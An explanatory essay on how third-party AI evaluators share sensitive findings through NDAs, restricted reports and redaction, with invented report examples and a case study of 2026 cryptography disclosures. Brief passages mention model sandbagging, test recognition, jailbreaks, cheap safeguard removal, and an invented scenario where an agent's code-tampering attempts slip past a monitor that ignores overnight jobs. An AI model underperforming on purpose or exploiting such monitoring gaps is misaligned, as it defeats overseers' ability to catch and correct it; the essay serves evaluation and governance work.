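# Sharing sensitive AI evaluation results: non-disclosure agreements, restricted reports and redaction

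## What outside evaluators learn and why some of it is withheld

In a third-party evaluation, an outside organisation (the evaluator) tests or reviews an AI model built by another company (the developer). The developers of the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, run their own tests before release, mainly for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Because developers have an interest in the results, several of them also let outside evaluators examine their models. These evaluators cannot publish everything they learn. Non-disclosure agreements, reports that go only to selected readers, and redaction limit what becomes public.

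The evaluators are a small, mixed group. METR, a nonprofit, studies how well models work on their own and how much they speed up AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model pursues an aim it hides from the people in charge of it. SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on making such checks more rigorous, reports that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors.

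The public mostly learns about this work from a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards (some developers call it a model card or model report). It includes a summary of the evaluator's findings, and sometimes the evaluator also publishes a longer report.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside assessment. In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods and draws its own conclusions about the model, as several teams did for GPT-5 on subjects from deception to hacking. In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, because few organisations outside the big developers could have repeated its tests.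 OpenAI had trained the model further towards harm to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. It spent several weeks sharing results and details of the method with reviewers, then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. In the third form, subject-matter experts probe the model. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of specialists tried biological scenarios they had devised and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice.

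All of these leave outsiders with sensitive material, but of different kinds. The gpt-oss reviewers learned how OpenAI had made a model more dangerous. The biologists obtained a model's answers to scenarios they had designed to be worrying.

### What evaluators may see

Evaluators with the least access send the model prompts and read its answers, much as paying customers do, but earlier. Some evaluators also get the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer. OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to these traces because they can reveal deliberate underperformance that the answers alone might never show.

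Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities usually also want a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers any request, even harmful ones. When a model refuses, evaluators learn that the safeguard worked that time, but not what the model could have done without it. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after its first year of testing, the UK AI Security Institute asks for such a version, the ability to switch safeguards off, and the developer's own test results to calibrate against.

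What outside evaluators learn varies a lot. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic staff member. It also had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible, which it used to run a few tests of its own. Most of the evidence therefore came from the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) complains more generally that evaluators often cannot verify what a developer tells them about a model, and that they get days for work that needs weeks.

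Some evaluators get much more access to a company's internal information. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined a report by Anthropic on the dangers of its own models, METR received, among other things, a draft of an internal review of that report and answers to more than two dozen questions about it. Later in 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power that went into each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

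Outside evaluators can also see records of things that have gone wrong. METR investigated a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Investigators in such cases may handle logs, internal messages and evidence about the victim.

Probably no evaluator sees everything. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists training data, source code, logs and organisational documents among the things a thorough check may need, but notes that in practice developers still decide how much access to give.

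### Five reasons for withholding

The easiest reason to accept for withholding a finding is that it might help an attacker or a weapon maker. If a model does well on a test of dangerous biological ability, the test records contain good answers to dangerous questions. This is usually called an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. The test method can be as hazardous as the result. The AI Security Institute counts knowledge of how to draw out harmful abilities and remove safeguards among the "extremely sensitive information" that evaluators hold. Anyone who reads a prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard can use it.

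Findings about the security of the developer's own systems are also sensitive, but for less time. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Publishing the details immediately would have revealed them to attackers. Most of the danger in describing a vulnerability goes away once the developer fixes it, whereas a biological method stays hazardous for as long as it works.

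Commercial secrecy is a more disputed reason for withholding information. Anthropic's examples of what it cannot share are information about computing power and training. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company describes its redactions as an attempt to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plainly a business interest. It may also be a safety interest, if one thinks that faster progress at every company leaves less time to make the models safe, and outsiders will find it very hard to tell how much each motive matters. Secrecy about training can also harm safety, because the withheld details may include part of how a developer makes its models safe. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out that companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details with rivals in private, so they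 learn from one another mainly through publication. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) reports that researchers at AI companies already read competitors' system cards for practical ideas on training and monitoring, and find too little detail in them.

Legal privilege, which protects certain communications between a client and a lawyer from compulsory disclosure, tends to limit what evaluators are shown in the first place. Under US law, a company that voluntarily shows such a communication to an outsider generally loses the protection, usually even if the outsider has promised confidentiality. After a serious incident that could lead to lawsuits, the developer therefore has a reason to withhold its lawyers' account of events from the evaluator. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a server log does not become privileged because a lawyer has read it.

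The last reason is the privacy of people and organisations that never agreed to take part. Logs can contain users' conversations, and an incident file may identify the company that an agent attacked. OpenAI's published sample contract terms cover information about customers and suppliers, but as part of OpenAI's own confidential business information, so any protection for the customers themselves is incidental.

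Cotra mentions limited staff capacity, alongside redaction, as a reason for gaps in published reports. Evaluators also keep some of their own material secret, because a test whose questions have leaked may measure only whether the model has seen them before. The AI Security Institute wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, and it does not want to reveal its full methods even to them.

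### What each tool acts on

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a person or organisation from passing on what they learn, with stated exceptions. A restricted report is a version of the results that goes only to named recipients or to readers who have been checked and approved. Redaction means removing words or figures from a document that others will still read.

An invented finding makes the difference easier to see. Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model, one that the public cannot yet use, and writes this in its notes:

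> With safeguards off, the model fixed a failed step in growing a virus in 14 of 20 attempts by suggesting change X. It gained this ability after the developer added training data of type Y.

X is an information hazard and Y is a trade secret. The NDA restricts the people who have read the note and leaves its text unchanged. They may not describe it to a journalist or a rival company, or to a health ministry unless the contract allows it. Unless someone takes a further step, the public does not learn that the problem exists.

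A restricted report might include the first sentence in full and go only to a government biosecurity team. The team needs X, because it cannot judge how serious the finding is without knowing what the model suggested, but it can probably do without Y. People outside the team would learn nothing new from the report.

Redaction produces a version that anyone can read, such as "With safeguards off, the model rescued a failed step in growing a virus in 14 of 20 attempts. [Details removed.]" The public learns the result and gets a fair idea of why it matters, but cannot judge whether the step was hard or whether the model's fix is in every textbook. Heavier redaction would also remove the "14 of 20" and leave only the evaluator's word that the model did well.

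Developers can combine these tools, and a good reason for using one may be a poor reason for refusing another. In late 2026 a committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted text of METR's study of the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined, saying that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case against publishing such material, but wrote that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". White had given a reason to redact the public version, but Byrne was asking for a restricted report, which rivals would see only if the committee leaked it.

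### Access and disclosure

The public wants an outside check because it cannot see the evidence, but all three tools keep some of that evidence hidden. Readers who had to trust the developer now have to trust the evaluator. That is an improvement if the evaluator is competent and independent, but readers would need the missing evidence to find out whether it is. In Cotra's view, outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but as far as possible they should not have to trust evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. I think that is a sensible place to draw the line for most scientific work. If evaluators delivered only verdicts, developers could more easily get away with hiring friendly ones. White accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off.

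That trade-off involves separate choices about what the evaluator gets to see (access) and what the public gets to read (disclosure). A researcher with an ordinary account on a released model has little access but can usually publish nearly everything. In METR's study of Anthropic's research, by contrast, the company gave METR access to a great deal of internal data, then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was still free to share its highest-level conclusions.

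Evaluators often get more access by agreeing to disclose less. A developer risks less by showing an evaluator a figure if it can redact the figure later, and an evaluator that insisted on publishing everything it saw would probably see less. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the Anthropic study, but if they were needed to get the report, "then so be it".

The public can benefit from outside evaluators' access to confidential evidence even when it never sees that evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of a document that Anthropic had published with redactions. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said publicly that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check this disagreement, but METR might not have raised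 it without access to the private version.

The amount of redaction in a report does not reliably show how much its conclusions depend on withheld evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, no further redacted information mattered to its conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, there were no specific redactions made at the company's request for it to comment on, but Anthropic's report still relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

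## Sorting findings by sensitivity and by reader

Most of what an evaluator writes down is harmless to publish. If the evaluator and the developer restrict the whole file as tightly as its most sensitive page, the public sees none of it. They therefore have to decide who can safely read each item.

### Four tests

The first consideration is how much harm disclosure would add to what is already public. A finding on an alarming subject can add little. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other works against a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher, but neither affected any system in use. Sensitivity also depends on quantity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues,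 2026) points out that the simulated tasks on which a developer trains its models are commercially sensitive mainly in bulk, so an evaluator can often look at a random sample without much risk.

The next question is whether the report's conclusion depends on the item. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what a reader needs to judge several common kinds of claim. If a developer says its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, the reader needs the prompts, the scoring rules, the judging procedure and the exact model version. If it says outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons "above threshold", the reader needs the test procedure, the scope of the tests, the threshold and the reason for choosing it. According to the paper, developers almost never publish the procedure or the reason. The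 reason for a threshold is seldom hazardous, though a procedure may be, so leaving out the reason is hard to justify on safety grounds.

Readers can check some results by running a single file. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, notes that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so the researchers can share the code and anyone can check whether it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, and even a computer-checked proof of it may need human experts to confirm that the theorem means what everyone thinks it means.

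The third test is how soon the item stops being sensitive. Charnock and colleagues mention a bug that left some of the AI agents at Anthropic unmonitored, which the company fixed less than 24 hours after METR identified it. A report published a month later can describe such a bug in full. It helps to write an end date or event ("when the developer has fixed it") beside every withheld item, because otherwise nobody has a reason to go back and release it.

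Finally, whether a summary would serve the reader as well as the full findings depends on what the reader has to decide. A hospital's IT manager needs to know which software to update but doesn't need the details of the attack, whereas another evaluator who wants to repeat a test will get little from a paragraph about it. Summaries also let people leave out awkward material. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss, which a developer may want to omit because it did no harm, even though it exposed an important weakness.

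Most items are easy to sort with these tests. If disclosing an item adds no harm, the evaluator can publish it. If disclosure adds harm but the conclusion does not depend on the item, the evaluator can usually leave it out. Items that are both hazardous and essential to the conclusion are harder. For these, either someone trustworthy reads the item and publicly reports their assessment, or the evaluator has to make a weaker claim.

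### Four levels of public disclosure

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, sort whole reports, not single items, into four levels. They write about embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer with employee-like access, but the levels fit other evaluations just as well.

At the lowest level of disclosure, the developer receives the findings and can act on them, but the public isn't told that a review took place. This protects sensitive information and may persuade a nervous company to let evaluators in. But the company faces no outside pressure to fix anything, and nobody outside can tell whether the evaluation was thorough.

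One step up, the evaluator announces that a review took place, with its purpose and dates, but publishes no findings. The public then knows about the review, and the company still takes little risk. Charnock and colleagues worry that this creates a false sense of security, since readers may take the announcement as a sign that the review went well. That seems right, and for readers in a hurry, such an announcement is arguably worse than none.

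A summary report gives the scope, the main findings, the access the evaluators had, the limits of the work and the recommendations. It takes less effort to write and to check for secrets than a full report, and the description of access by itself helps readers decide how much to trust the rest. But readers cannot examine the evidence, and the evaluators and the developer may argue for a long time about which findings to include.

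A detailed report adds the methods, specific findings, evidence and reasoning. Readers can then separate well-supported conclusions from guesses, and other developers can learn how the evaluators found each weakness. But a detailed report takes more work to prepare, is more likely to expose something sensitive, and may discourage companies from cooperating if they are free to refuse.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but the evaluator would have the final say over the text. They also discuss an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings if the public were still told the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would also let them reduce an unwelcome report to those basic facts. If most reviews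 under such clauses still led to a report, readers would probably take a missing one as bad news, which would weaken the protection the clause was meant to give.

All four levels concern the general public. Charnock and colleagues assume that relevant staff at the developer always see the full findings. They propose that a named senior employee be responsible for the response, that serious or unresolved problems go to the board or a similar body, and that in exceptional cases the evaluator write a "largely unredacted" report for a government body. A company could therefore publish only a summary and still answer to well-informed critics, provided that those critics have the power to act.

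### Claims that nobody outside can check

Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford start from the claim and ask how far it can be relied on. In May 2026, they proposed a system for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Anyone submitting a paper that says a leading AI model is safe enough, or falls below some danger threshold, would list each such claim and assign it to one of three tiers.

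- *Public.* The authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, or enough of a substitute for others to rerun the test. The claim counts in full.
- *Controlled.* Release would create a real risk, so a confidential panel examines the material. The public gets a summary of methods and results, the reasons for each redaction, and a statement of what the panel covered. The claim counts as strong but qualified.
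- *Restricted.* Even confidential review is not feasible. The authors state the claim and explain why nobody can check it, and it may then serve only as background. It cannot support a conclusion such as "below threshold" or "ready for release".

Published papers would carry a matching label: "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim". Vishwarupe and colleagues call reducing a claim's strength "right-scaling".

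They show how this would work with an invented paper about a model's willingness to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The panel reviews the paper's main claim, that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts, and finds it adequately supported, with three caveats. The AI judge that scored the answers disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. The testers did not give the model the tools to act as an agent, and they did not check whether it behaved differently because it recognised a test. A second claim, about refusals on a public set of prompts, stays fully public. A third, that 90 days of use brought no escalating incidents, may appear only as context. The public learns three specific reasons for caution without seeing the secret prompts. Most developers' summaries would offer less.

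One objection is that companies would publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most significant work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it standing. That may hold for research papers, but it doesn't apply to system cards, which no conference reviews and where developers make many of their safety claims. Capacity is also limited, since the pilot would take at most five papers a cycle, each needing an estimated 40 to 60 hours of panel time. The panel would draw on a small pool of experts, some with ties to the companies they would judge, so the proposal excludes people with recent collaborations or funding and logs who opened what.

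Any evaluator can adopt the rule about weaker claims immediately, without these arrangements. If nobody independent has seen the evidence that a model is safe, the report can describe the developer's belief but should not endorse it.

### A ten-item report, sorted

Suppose an evaluator spends three weeks at a developer. The evaluator tests how well an unreleased model breaks into computer networks, and whether the developer would notice if AI agents running on the model misbehaved inside the company. The developer plans to let customers fine-tune the model on their own data. The evaluator concludes that the model can break into a small company's network without help, and that the developer's monitoring would probably catch a misbehaving agent.

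All ten items below are invented. "Summarised" means the public gets a less detailed version, "restricted" means only named readers get the item, and "withheld" means it stays with the evaluator and the developer.

| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score: the model completed 11 of 20 practice break-ins | Public | The first conclusion rests on it, and it teaches an attacker no technique. The margin of error, roughly 34% to 74%, goes with it. |
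| Full list of the 20 tasks | Summarised | Readers need to know how hard the tasks were. The full text could end up in training data and spoil the test. |
| A jailbreak prompt that defeated the safeguards | Restricted to the developer and government testers | Anyone could copy it. The public learns that the evaluator found one, and how long it took. |
| Cost of stripping out the safeguards by further training: under $500 | Public, but disputed | It matters to anyone deciding whether the planned release is wise. The method stays out. |
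| Training-compute figure | Withheld | Rivals would like to have it, and neither conclusion uses it. |
| A bug that hid some agents' actions from the monitors | Public after the fix | The developer repaired it in a day, and it shows that the monitoring had a hole. |
| A new flaw that the model found in another company's software | Restricted to that company until it issues a fix | Only that company can repair it, and early publication would expose its customers. |
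| A near miss: an agent picked up a customer's password but did not use it | Summarised | It bears directly on the second conclusion. The customer's name adds nothing. |
| An engineer's remark that nobody reads the alerts at weekends | Summarised, but disputed | It may undermine the second conclusion, but it could identify the engineer. |
| Limits on access: the evaluator could not read the model's reasoning | Public | It gives away no secret and tells readers how far to trust the results. |

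The compute figure is easy to withhold here only because of this report's subject. In a study of how fast a company's models are improving, the same figure might be central, and readers would lose a great deal without it.

The engineer's remark is harder to handle because the most dangerous reader may be the engineer's own boss. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may tell evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management, and may also censor themselves around evaluators. If the team has four people, even an anonymous version in the developer's private copy could identify the engineer. The best solution is to check the alert logs. If they show that alerts sat unread from Friday to Monday, the evaluator can report that and drop the remark. If the logs are inconclusive, the evaluator could reasonably publish a vague version of the remark, so that readers don't trust monitoring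 that may not work, or protect the engineer by omitting it and weakening the conclusion. The choice probably depends on what the evaluator promised before the interview.

People could also disagree about whether to publish the $500 figure. The price alone doesn't reveal the method, and a regulator or a customer would want to know that the safeguards are cheap to remove. But an attacker who learns that somebody has done it for $500 knows the attempt is worth making, and doubt about that may have been part of the protection. Waiting to publish the figure until the developer closes the route would satisfy many people on both sides. If the developer releases the model without closing it, though, continuing to withhold the figure mostly protects the launch.

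Once the findings are sorted, someone who did not sort them should read all of the public version, because two harmless items can together reveal a sensitive one. Outsiders with time and skill will try to work out what is missing.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

That happened within days in December 2026. The secret findings came from the developers' own researchers rather than outside evaluators, but the sorting problem was the same.

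On December 2 the NSA, the US agency that breaks and protects codes, and two other government offices announced that American AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates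 of discovery.

Withholding the method is easy to defend, because a working attack on widely used encryption would harm a great many people and a mathematical weakness cannot be patched quickly. The method stays sensitive until the world has moved to other encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will surely take longer.

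The name of the affected method is hard to classify. Neither the companies nor the government gave it, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported that they also did not say whether the discoveries break anything outright or only weaken it somewhat. Johnson describes rumours spreading in the absence of information, including fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. Many people also mistook unrelated research on post-quantum methods, which Anthropic had published on November 30, for the secret findings. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that cryptocurrencies plunged while investors tried to make sense of the warnings.

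Silence did not keep the name entirely secret either. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA had told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some in wide use on websites. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, inferred from the methods the guidance flagged that the secret might be an attack that uses ordinary computers against 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for web encryption. It also reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier passed on a similar claim from a source he considered reliable. None of this confirms what the companies found, but a hostile government can read the guidance as closely as Valsorda did, and an ordinary system administrator probably cannot.

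Soghoian also objects to who made the decision to keep the details secret. As he understands it, the experts who know them have promised secrecy and would lose access if they spoke, so they cannot correct the rumours. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in decisions to keep such weaknesses secret, and he warns that a panicked switch to new encryption could cost more and break more than a planned one. By the standard that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose, the assurance that there is no immediate threat has had a kind of confidential review, since the government consulted the companies in making its assessment. It still lacks a public statement from an independent panel about what the reviewers saw and how sure they are.

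The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser defends caution about publication but opposes slowing research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She calls responsible disclosure essential, particularly when people need time to understand a discovery and put protections in place. But she argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open research and attempted attacks, and that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their joint statement.

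Other people in the field had welcomed the research for a related reason. Willison (2026) quotes a comment from July, after the HAWK result, that AI is getting good at attacking codes at an ideal time because the world is now choosing new ones. This argument is weaker for a secret attack on a method that billions of people already rely on than for an attack that everyone can study before a method goes into use.

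The joint statement contains some evidence for Goldwasser's view that discoveries spread. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could well do the same. This supports continuing the research, but it also means the secret may not last, and defenders should get whatever they need to act before it gets out. On that reasoning, the companies were right to withhold the method, and the case for naming the affected family of encryption looks fairly strong, especially once the official guidance had pointed towards it. The main reason to hesitate is that an outsider cannot tell how much the name would give away. If a skilled team could rebuild the attack from the name alone, withholding it may have been the better choice.

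## Writing the non-disclosure agreement and the right to publish

An evaluator rarely decides alone what to publish. The contract it signs before the evaluation usually specifies who makes the final decision, so the evaluator agrees to those terms without knowing what it will find.

Developers want these contracts because an evaluator without one could describe an unreleased model to a rival. OpenAI presents its NDAs as a way to share non-public information with assessors. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to show that they can handle privileged access responsibly before they get it, which includes keeping to confidentiality agreements. Without such promises developers would share less, though nobody knows how much less. But many agreements also give the developer a say over the evaluator's own conclusions, and the need to protect the developer's secrets doesn't automatically justify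 that.

### The clauses OpenAI published

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so some evaluators may have signed agreements with different wording. The excerpts also seem to come from more than one contract, since the evaluator is called a "Supplier" in some passages and a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" in another.

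Under the Supplier contract, confidential information includes anything about OpenAI's business, finances, products, technology or research that the evaluator gets access to during the work. It also includes the evaluator's own "Work Product", which presumably means the results, notes and draft report, so the evaluator's conclusions become confidential as soon as it writes them down. The terms of the contract are confidential too, so an evaluator bound by this clause could not tell its readers that it needed permission to publish, although OpenAI has now disclosed this itself.

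The evaluator must keep all of this secret and may use it only to do work for OpenAI. Read literally, the limit on use stops an evaluator from using what it learned at OpenAI to design a better test for another company's model, and a report comparing several developers would need separate permission.

The definition has three exceptions. The evaluator is free to use information that becomes public through no fault of its own, that it can show it already had, or that it properly received from someone else. An evaluator that brings its own tests would therefore be wise to keep dated copies from before the work began. The Researcher contract adds an exception for information that people at the evaluator develop independently, without access to OpenAI's secrets. A large firm could use this exception by keeping two teams apart, but an organisation with a dozen staff would struggle to do so.

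A separate clause in the Supplier contract restores some of the rights that the definition removes. The evaluator may use its work for research, education and academic publication, but not for commercial purposes. It may not reveal confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and it must submit the text for written approval before "any publication or disclosure". A conference talk or a private briefing to a health ministry also counts as a disclosure. The published wording sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and lists no grounds for refusal. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which is a narrower review than the clause allows. As examples of work published after such a review, it cites detailed reports by METR and the security firm Irregular on GPT-5, and by Apollo Research on the earlier model o1. OpenAI has therefore approved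 substantial work, but the clause would also allow it to block a report for being embarrassing.

The outputs of unreleased models are confidential, and so is any work the evaluator produces by using them. This restriction depends on whether the model is public on the proposed publication date, so an evaluator that tests a model in July and publishes after an August release may no longer face it, though the evaluator still needs approval. However, the definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots", and many of the versions that evaluators test never reach the public. Developers do not normally sell the helpful-only versions that show what a model can do without safeguards, so results from those could stay confidential indefinitely. The same would apply if OpenAI cancelled a release because the tests had gone badly.

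The Researcher contract is more generous in two ways. It lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from a version of the technology that anyone can use. It also requires them to keep each piece of information secret for only two years after OpenAI disclosed it, except for trade secrets, which they must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training method would easily qualify. It is much less clear whether the number of times a model failed a safety test would, and an evaluator that publishes the number breaks its contract if it does. Even if the number isn't a trade secret, a result published after two years is mostly of historical interest, because the developer will probably have replaced the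 model several times.

Finally, the Researcher contract allows disclosures that a law or court order requires. The researcher must make diligent efforts to limit what it hands over, seek confidential treatment or a protective order (a court's restriction on who may see the material), and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception covers a subpoena, but not a non-binding request from an official or an evaluator's unprompted warning to a regulator, although whistleblower law may protect some people who give such warnings.

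### Five terms and one bad result

Requiring approval before publication is the most restrictive of five common ways to divide control over a report. The differences are clearest when a result is unwelcome.

Suppose an evaluator tests the system that a developer uses to monitor its own AI agents. The evaluator has an unreleased model make 40 staged attempts to tamper with the company's code, and then writes:

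> The monitoring system missed 12 of 40 attempts, mostly because it does not check jobs that run overnight. We do not think the company can rely on it.

The developer is about to publish a system card in which it calls its monitoring reliable. The evaluator's draft contains an embarrassing number, a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and a judgment.

An *approval right* lets the developer block publication, in which case the public learns nothing. If the contract's terms are also secret, the evaluator cannot explain its silence. The developer may be more likely to negotiate the wording than to refuse outright, and might agree to "The monitoring system caught most attempts." That is true, since the system caught 28 of the 40, but it would give readers a much better impression of the system than the evaluator has.

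An *exit clause* lets the developer stop publication of the report but not rewrite it. In the version that Charnock and colleagues discuss, if the developer used the clause, readers would learn only that an evaluator had examined the monitoring system, and when. This gives the developer a reason not to use it, since any favourable findings in the report would also go unpublished. The clause can still affect the wording, because a developer that lets the evaluator know it is considering leaving has much the same bargaining power as one with a right to approve the report.

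An *open-ended redaction right* guarantees that some report will appear, but the developer can remove anything that isn't already public. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, accepted such a term for their investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms of the work. In our example, the developer could remove the "12 of 40" and the overnight gap. It might also remove the judgment, unless the contract protected it separately, as METR's 2026 agreement with Anthropic did for METR's highest-level conclusions. Readers could then be left with "We tested the monitoring system" and a black bar. That is only slightly more informative than an exit, although readers who see the bar can at least ask about it.

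A *redaction right limited to listed categories* changes the result a lot. Charnock and colleagues describe a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The developer could remove the overnight gap on security grounds, at least until it had fixed the gap. The "12 of 40" and the judgment should stay. The weak point is "commercially sensitive". A developer could argue that it covers any number that might put customers off, so who settles such disputes probably matters as much as what is on the list.

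With only a *right to comment on errors*, the developer reads the draft and has a fixed time to respond. For example, the developer might show that three of the 12 missed attempts ran while staff had switched the monitoring off for maintenance. The evaluator would check this, agree, and change the figure to 9 of 37. If the developer also objected to the evaluator's judgment, the evaluator could keep the judgment and print the objection beside it. A sensible evaluator would leave the overnight gap out of the report until the developer had fixed it, but the developer cannot require this under this arrangement. An outside evaluator that has known the system for only two weeks may also reveal more than it realises.

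That last risk is a fair reason for a developer to want some power to redact when an evaluator has deep access to its systems. The best compromise then seems to be a short list of categories the developer may redact, with an independent way to settle disputes. An evaluator that has only sent prompts to a model and read the answers could leak much less, so the developer should usually need only a right to comment on errors and an agreement about hazardous results.

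Developers will sometimes accept much less than a right to approve publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval, although the report left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

The contract also has to address when the evaluator may publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI issued for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix problems before publication. A few weeks' delay would be reasonable for the overnight gap. But a delay with no end date can let the developer block publication, just as an approval right would. If the developer releases the model in the meantime, customers will decide whether to buy it based on a system card that the evaluator knows is wrong.

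### What developers say they allow

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, surveyed AI developers about the publication of evaluation results for its AI Safety Index, which grades them on safety. In the July 2025 edition, OpenAI answered that evaluators could publish freely if they tested a released model independently, but needed its approval to publish results from testing before release. OpenAI also said that it had "the final say" over what went into its system cards, and that it showed evaluators any summary of their work before publishing it.

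The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, ticked four of the survey's options, ranging from publication without approval to publication by the company after possible redactions. All four can be true, because the survey asked companies to tick every arrangement that had applied to any evaluator. Zhipu did not say which arrangements applied to which evaluators, and it preferred not to name them. xAI reported that it had commissioned no outside testing of dangerous capabilities before release.

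By the late 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute had information on publication for five of the eight developers it covered, from survey answers and company documents. It had found no mention of external evaluation for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

| Developer | Reported arrangement, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction. Anthropic also writes its own summary of their findings. |
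| OpenAI | Evaluators may publish freely about independent tests of a released model. Work from before release needs approval. |
| Google DeepMind | Evaluators hand over their analyses and raw data, and company staff write the reports. |
| xAI | Evaluators may publish after company review or possible redaction. |
| Z.ai | Evaluators may publish without approval once the model is out. |

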